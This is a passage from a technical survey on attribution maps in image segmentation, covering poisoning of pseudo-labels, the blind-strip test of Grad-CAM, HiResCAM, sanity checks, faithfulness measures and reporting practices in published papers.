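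Semi-supervised classifiers learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, whose labels they guess during training. Attacks can work through these guessed labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) reported attacks that controlled only 0.1% of the unlabelled images, and found that more accurate training methods were easier to attack. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tracked the guessed labels during a backdoor attack and found that the success rate rose as the guesses for the poisoned images shifted to the attacker's class. Both papers study classifiers that give each image a single label, so they don't show whether an attacker could control the shape of a mask.

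The closest experiment on segmentation is *UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which aims to protect private photographs by making them useless for training. A generator adds noise that makes the training task too easy, so the segmentation network learns to recognise the noise instead of the objects. The noise is limited to 8/255 on the protected objects, and the human-drawn masks stay correct. The table shows the results for DeepLabV3 on VOC.

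| Training images | mIoU on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 75.1 |
| All with noise | 5.8 |
| All with noise, then Gaussian filtering | 7.3 |
| All with noise, with adversarial training | 23.1 |
| All with noise, then JPEG compression | 44.8 |
| 20% clean, 80% with noise | 72.4 |

Small perturbations of training images can thus ruin a segmentation network, but here the attacker had to alter nearly all of them. When 20% of the images were clean, the network's performance recovered almost completely, and training on those clean images alone gave 71.5%. The altered images were nearly useless for training, but they didn't introduce errors. Spoiled pseudo-masks could do more damage per image because they would add wrong labels.

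Researchers could test how errors in the map reach the mask by running a standard pipeline on VOC with plain CAMs, IRN and DeepLab. They would perturb 1%, 10%, 50% or all of the 10,582 training images at 8/255 to move each map off the object without changing the classifier's predictions. One version would move the maps to random places, and another would always move them to the same kind of background, such as water for boats. Random noise of the same size would serve as a baseline.

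*UnSeg* shows why measuring only the final mIoU wouldn't be enough. The perturbation could harm the segmentation network directly, even if the pseudo-masks stayed correct. Training four networks would separate the two effects:

| | Original pseudo-masks | Spoiled pseudo-masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | Normal result | Effect of wrong labels alone |
| Perturbed images | Effect of the perturbation alone | Full attack |

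The researchers would also need to retrain the classifier on the perturbed images. The attribution attacks described so far target a classifier with fixed weights, but in WSSS the perturbed images are part of the classifier's training data. A perturbation computed on one classifier may stop working on another that has been trained on it. The attacker's task is much easier if the pipeline takes its maps from a public model without further training.

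At each stage, the researchers should compare the seeds, pseudo-masks and final segmentations with human-drawn masks, class by class. If the argument about cancelling errors is right, random displacement should harm the pseudo-masks much more than the trained network. Consistent displacement should do the network little harm while it affects a minority of boat images, but sharply reduce its accuracy once most pseudo-masks for "boat" contain water.

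## What a map can show about a network

A segmentation researcher can compare a map with a human-drawn mask, but there is no such reference for which parts of an image a classifier used, because nobody can mark those parts by hand. One way around this is to build a network that can't use part of the image and check whether its maps highlight that part.

### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used a version of VGG-16 in which the bottom 54 of an image's 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot affect the output. VGG-16 has three dense layers after its convolutional layers, and the first has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. The researchers removed the last pooling step, which left final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set the first dense layer's weights to zero for the bottom nine rows of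 cells. Only the top five rows of cells can then affect the output. Each of those cells depends on a large area of the image, so the top 170 pixel rows can still affect the output.

The network was trained on ImageNet and reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy. The same network without the blind strip reached 71.5%, so the version with the strip is still a realistic classifier.

The researchers tested it on two sets of 100 images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the blind strip. They made each image in the first set by joining parts of two ImageNet photographs, and generated the second set with DALL·E 3.

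Their measure is the ℓ2 norm of the scores in the strip divided by the ℓ2 norm of the whole map. The table below gives it as a percentage. A correct map scores 0%, and a uniform map would score √(54/224), or 49%.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
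| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM put some of its score in the strip of the image that the network cannot use. The error is easy to overestimate because the measure is a ratio of vector lengths. A map that scores 22.7 has only about 5% of its total squared score in the strip. The test is also hard because the strip contains a second animal of the right class. The feature maps would probably respond less to a strip that contained only grass.

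### One weight for a whole feature map

The error arises when Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Suppose an image is a row of four cells, with one dog on the left and another in the last cell, and a feature map that responds to fur has the values (4, 2, 0, 4). A single dense layer gives these cells weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the right half doesn't affect the output. The logit is 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 12, all from the dog on the left.

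Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 1, then multiplies the whole feature map by 1. The result is (4, 2, 0, 4), so the ignored dog scores as high as the other dog.

The other methods in the table that fail also multiply each feature map by a single weight, and differ mainly in how they compute it. Ablation-CAM uses the drop in the class score when it removes that feature map, while Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the masked image the highest class score. EigenCAM does not use the dense layers, and it did slightly worse than a uniform map.

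Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a smaller, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one dense layer, whose weights for the lower half of the image are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random, with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at a cell is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|_2$$

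Here $m$ is the patch of the image that the cell covers, and the feature maps measure $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and the same formula applies to the half the network uses and the half it ignores.

The final ReLU in Grad-CAM explains why. Each feature map gets a random weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the same is true of the weighted sum at any cell. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM does nothing to exclude unused cells. It doesn't show how strongly a trained network's map would highlight them; the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

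This kind of error can occur only if the layers after the feature maps treat positions differently. Global average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so using one number for the whole feature map is exactly right. Plain CAMs, and segmentation pipelines that use them, therefore avoid this error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their choice of a single dense layer by pointing out that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a standard ResNet pools before that layer, so nobody could give it a blind strip this way.

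### What HiResCAM repairs

The remedy is older than the experiment. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}\, f_k(i,j)$$

In the example with two dogs, this gives (8, 4, 0, 0), which adds up to the logit of 12. In any network with one dense layer, the logit is a sum of weights times cell values, plus a bias, and the derivative with respect to each cell value is its weight. Each score in the map is therefore exactly what that cell added to the logit. With global average pooling, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map after normalisation.

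Draelos and Carin point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16. HiResCAM scored zero in the blind strip because the gradient there is zero, but that doesn't show that the rest of its map was right. Suppose the later layers add the values of two cells and cap the sum at 1. If both cells have the value 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. Yet removing both cells would lower the output from 1 to 0.

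HiResCAM also doesn't solve the problem of tracing feature-map cells back to pixels. In the masked VGG-16, its enlarged map is zero over 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no effect on the output. The remaining 37% of the image can affect the output through cells higher up, which the map doesn't show. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden corner patches exploited the same mismatch between where evidence appears in the feature maps and which pixels produced it.

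A more faithful map can be a worse segmentation label. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, the more faithful method, on VOC, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU with human-drawn masks on both networks, at 31.8% against 29.1% on ResNet-34 and 29.4% against 28.9% on DenseNet-121. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers chose the Grad-CAM map more often as the one more focused on the object. For sofas, the split was 80% to 13% in favour of Grad-CAM, and the rest saw no difference.

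Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and gets a low IoU. They suggest using the IoU of a faithful map to judge the network instead, and infer from their low scores that both networks relied partly on the background. The low scores alone don't support this, because a map also scores low if it covers too little of the object. If a dog's head is a quarter of the animal's area in the image, a map that marks only the head has an IoU of 0.25 without including any background. The share of the map that lies on the object would be a better measure of how much a network relies on the background.

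### Sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simpler tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), the first compares the maps before and after replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. The second compares the maps with those of a network trained on randomly assigned labels. An attribution method fails if its maps stay the same, because that means they don't depend on what the network learned.

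Guided backpropagation failed the first check because its maps looked much the same after the weights had become random. Draelos and Carin report that Grad-CAM passed, as do Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey rate the Grad-CAM family as only a partial pass because its variants differ. Draelos and Carin count the gradient multiplied by the input as a failure, but Sarpong and Commey count it as a pass and note that results depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

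A method can pass these checks without producing faithful maps. In the example with two dogs, Grad-CAM's map depends on the average of the dense layer's weights, so randomizing the weights would change the map. Grad-CAM would therefore pass the first check while still highlighting a dog that the network ignores. A method that computed a perfectly faithful map and then flipped it from left to right would pass both checks, because the flipped map changes whenever the original does, but it would mark the wrong side of the picture. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

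### Testing a map by changing the image

A direct test of faithfulness is to change the image and see whether the map predicted the effect on the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses one such measure, infidelity:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the change subtracted from the image $x$, $\phi$ is the map and $f$ is the network's output. Infidelity is the average squared error from using $\phi \cdot I$ to predict how much the output will fall. Its value depends on which changes one averages over.

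Removing part of an image also produces a picture unlike any in the training data, and the output may change simply because of that. *AttributionLab* (2023) studied this with networks built so that the relevant pixels were known. When these networks responded unpredictably to unfamiliar images, tests based on removing or adding pixels ranked the attribution methods differently than a direct comparison with the relevant pixels did.

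One response, called ROAR, removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the altered images. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall more than it would with random pixels removed. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. However, the new network can learn to rely on the remaining pixels, so the test is weaker evidence about the original network. With a blind strip, part of the correct map is known in advance, but the test needs a specially trained network and can only detect errors inside the strip.

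*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which is about text, defines an attribution method as faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of changes to the input and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of those changes within the tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way.

### Is a fragile map a wrong map?

This definition helps with a dispute about attribution attacks. One view is that a map can't be trusted as an explanation if invisible changes to the image alter it. Ghorbani and colleagues write that an explanation must be robust if people are to trust it. They imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. It would be disconcerting if a scan that looked identical, with the same diagnosis, produced a map that highlighted a different place. Dombrowski and colleagues raise the same concern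 about doctors, and *Robust Explainability* lists low sensitivity to minor changes as a feature of a good attribution method.

The opposing view is that the network's behaviour really did change, and the map correctly reflects this. Ghorbani and colleagues also argue for this view, blaming the fragile network rather than the attribution method. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise blame the network's curvature.

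We can test both arguments on the two-pixel network from earlier, which outputs the larger of its two values. Its gradient map is (1, 0) for the image (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) for the image (0.99, 1). Both maps give the exact effect of tiny changes on the output. In the first image, for example, lowering the first pixel by 0.005 lowers the output by 0.005, and lowering the second has no effect.

A user may instead want to know what would happen if a pixel were missing. For the first image, the gradient map predicts that setting the first pixel to 0 would lower the output by 1, but the output would fall by only 0.01 because the second pixel would then determine it. A smoothed map of (0.5, 0.5) is wrong about tiny changes but better for this question. Infidelity, averaged over removing the first pixel, the second pixel and both, is 0.33 for the gradient map and 0.16 for the smoothed one.

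The defence of fragile maps therefore works for tiny changes, but almost by definition, since a gradient map always shows the gradient. People usually have larger changes in mind, such as covering the truck in a photograph. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects gradient methods for this reason. If covering the truck has the same effect in two images that look identical, two very different maps can't both predict that effect correctly, so fragility is a warning sign when maps are used to predict the effects of larger changes.

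The perturbation may still have changed what the network relies on. To test this, one could cover the truck, and then the cloud that the attack highlighted, in both the original and the perturbed image. If covering the cloud lowers the "truck" logit only in the perturbed image, the new map is right and the network is fragile. Heo and colleagues used a similar test to show that the maps of their altered networks were wrong.

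The defence is stronger for a plain CAM. With global average pooling, the CAM splits the logit exactly into contributions from each cell, so if the map moves, the evidence in the last layer has moved too. This may not hold for Grad-CAM in a network with dense layers.

A map can meet the demand for stability and still be wrong. Some of the maps that Anani and colleagues certified were nearly the same for every image. If a perturbation changes what the network uses, a map that stays the same fails to show that change.

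Stability and faithfulness don't have to conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe a result that the map with the lowest infidelity, for a given distribution of changes to the image, is a kind of smoothed gradient. Smoothing makes a map more stable and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity. In their view, the real tension is between faithfulness at one image and average faithfulness over its neighbourhood.

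*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) approximates the median of the attribution maps for randomly varied copies of an image. In its experiments, this slightly reduced the faithfulness of some attribution methods on the usual measures, but clearly increased it on the paper's own robust versions of those measures.

### Four properties and three uses

Besides stability and faithfulness, people expect a map to cover the whole object and to mark what a person would consider relevant. A less faithful method can do better on these last two properties. In the comparison between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Grad-CAM was less faithful, but it had the higher IoU and the crowd workers preferred it. Which properties matter depends on what the map is used for.

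| Property | Auditing a network | Medical use | Segmentation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Needed if someone may have altered the images | Needed, because repeat scans differ slightly | Useful, if the map is also right |
| Faithfulness | Essential | Essential for checking the network | Not required |
| Complete coverage | Can hide a narrow cue | Needed for outlining a lesion | Essential |
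| Agreement with human judgement | Not evidence of correctness | Needed for locating a lesion | Essential, since people draw the reference masks |

An auditor looks for cases where the network relies on the wrong thing, so a map that always marks the object is of no use. If a faithful map highlights the tracks in a photograph of a train, the tracks contributed to that prediction, but the network might still recognise a train without them. The auditor can test this with photographs of trains that aren't on tracks. Sarpong and Commey warn that people often read maps as showing cause and effect, which standard attribution methods don't establish without strong extra assumptions. Even a faithful method may not be enough when a supplier has altered the network, because some alterations work by changing the gradients.

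One use of a map in medicine is to check whether the network relied on a sensible part of the scan. Draelos and Carin give chest CT examples in which Grad-CAM suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a sound prediction.

The other purpose is to find the disease, as in the biopsy example. Even a faithful map can mislead here, because the network may recognise a tumour from one edge or from signs elsewhere in the scan. Before using maps to choose a biopsy site, a hospital would need to compare them with lesions outlined by specialists. For biomedical work generally, Sarpong and Commey recommend using methods whose scores add up to the change in the output, viewing several methods side by side, and testing with medical experts.

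An attribution map can be useful for segmentation without being faithful to the classifier, as AdvCAM showed by adding parts of the object that the classifier had barely used. A faithful map can still help explain why the pseudo-masks are bad. If the pseudo-masks for "boat" contain water, the map can show whether the classifier relies on water or the refinement step spread the label too far.

### How researchers report their maps

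*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. It has no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who uses Grad-CAM must choose what to use in their place. The paper identifies six candidate places in each layer and two ways to average the gradients. In a standard 12-layer model, these choices alone give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 possible maps.

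For the audit's example photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. The classifier in such a model uses only one special token, so the gradients for the image patches vanish in that layer.

Only 26 of the 175 papers justified their version of Grad-CAM or explicitly relied on earlier work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. The papers came from a limited set of conferences and one journal, so the proportions may differ in other venues.

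Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, while 23 used them as part of a method, for instance to guide segmentation, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. Wall and colleagues argue that incomplete reporting matters most when a map serves as evidence, since readers can't tell how the researchers produced it.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Researchers should state which output they explained, such as a logit or a probability, and how they clipped, normalised or thresholded the map before showing it. They should also report at least one sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Because each attribution method rests on its own assumptions, Sarpong and Commey treat disagreement between two methods as informative about the network only if the methods share basic choices, such as the reference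 image. They also report that popular measures of faithfulness often correlate weakly with each other, so a single good score is not strong evidence that a map is faithful.

Having more than 100 possible maps isn't in itself a problem for segmentation, because researchers can try several and keep the one that best matches a set of human-drawn masks, as long as they test it on other images. Someone explaining a prediction has no such reference. If they choose the map that looks most convincing, they favour maps that agree with human judgement and may miss the cases in which the network relied on something unexpected.
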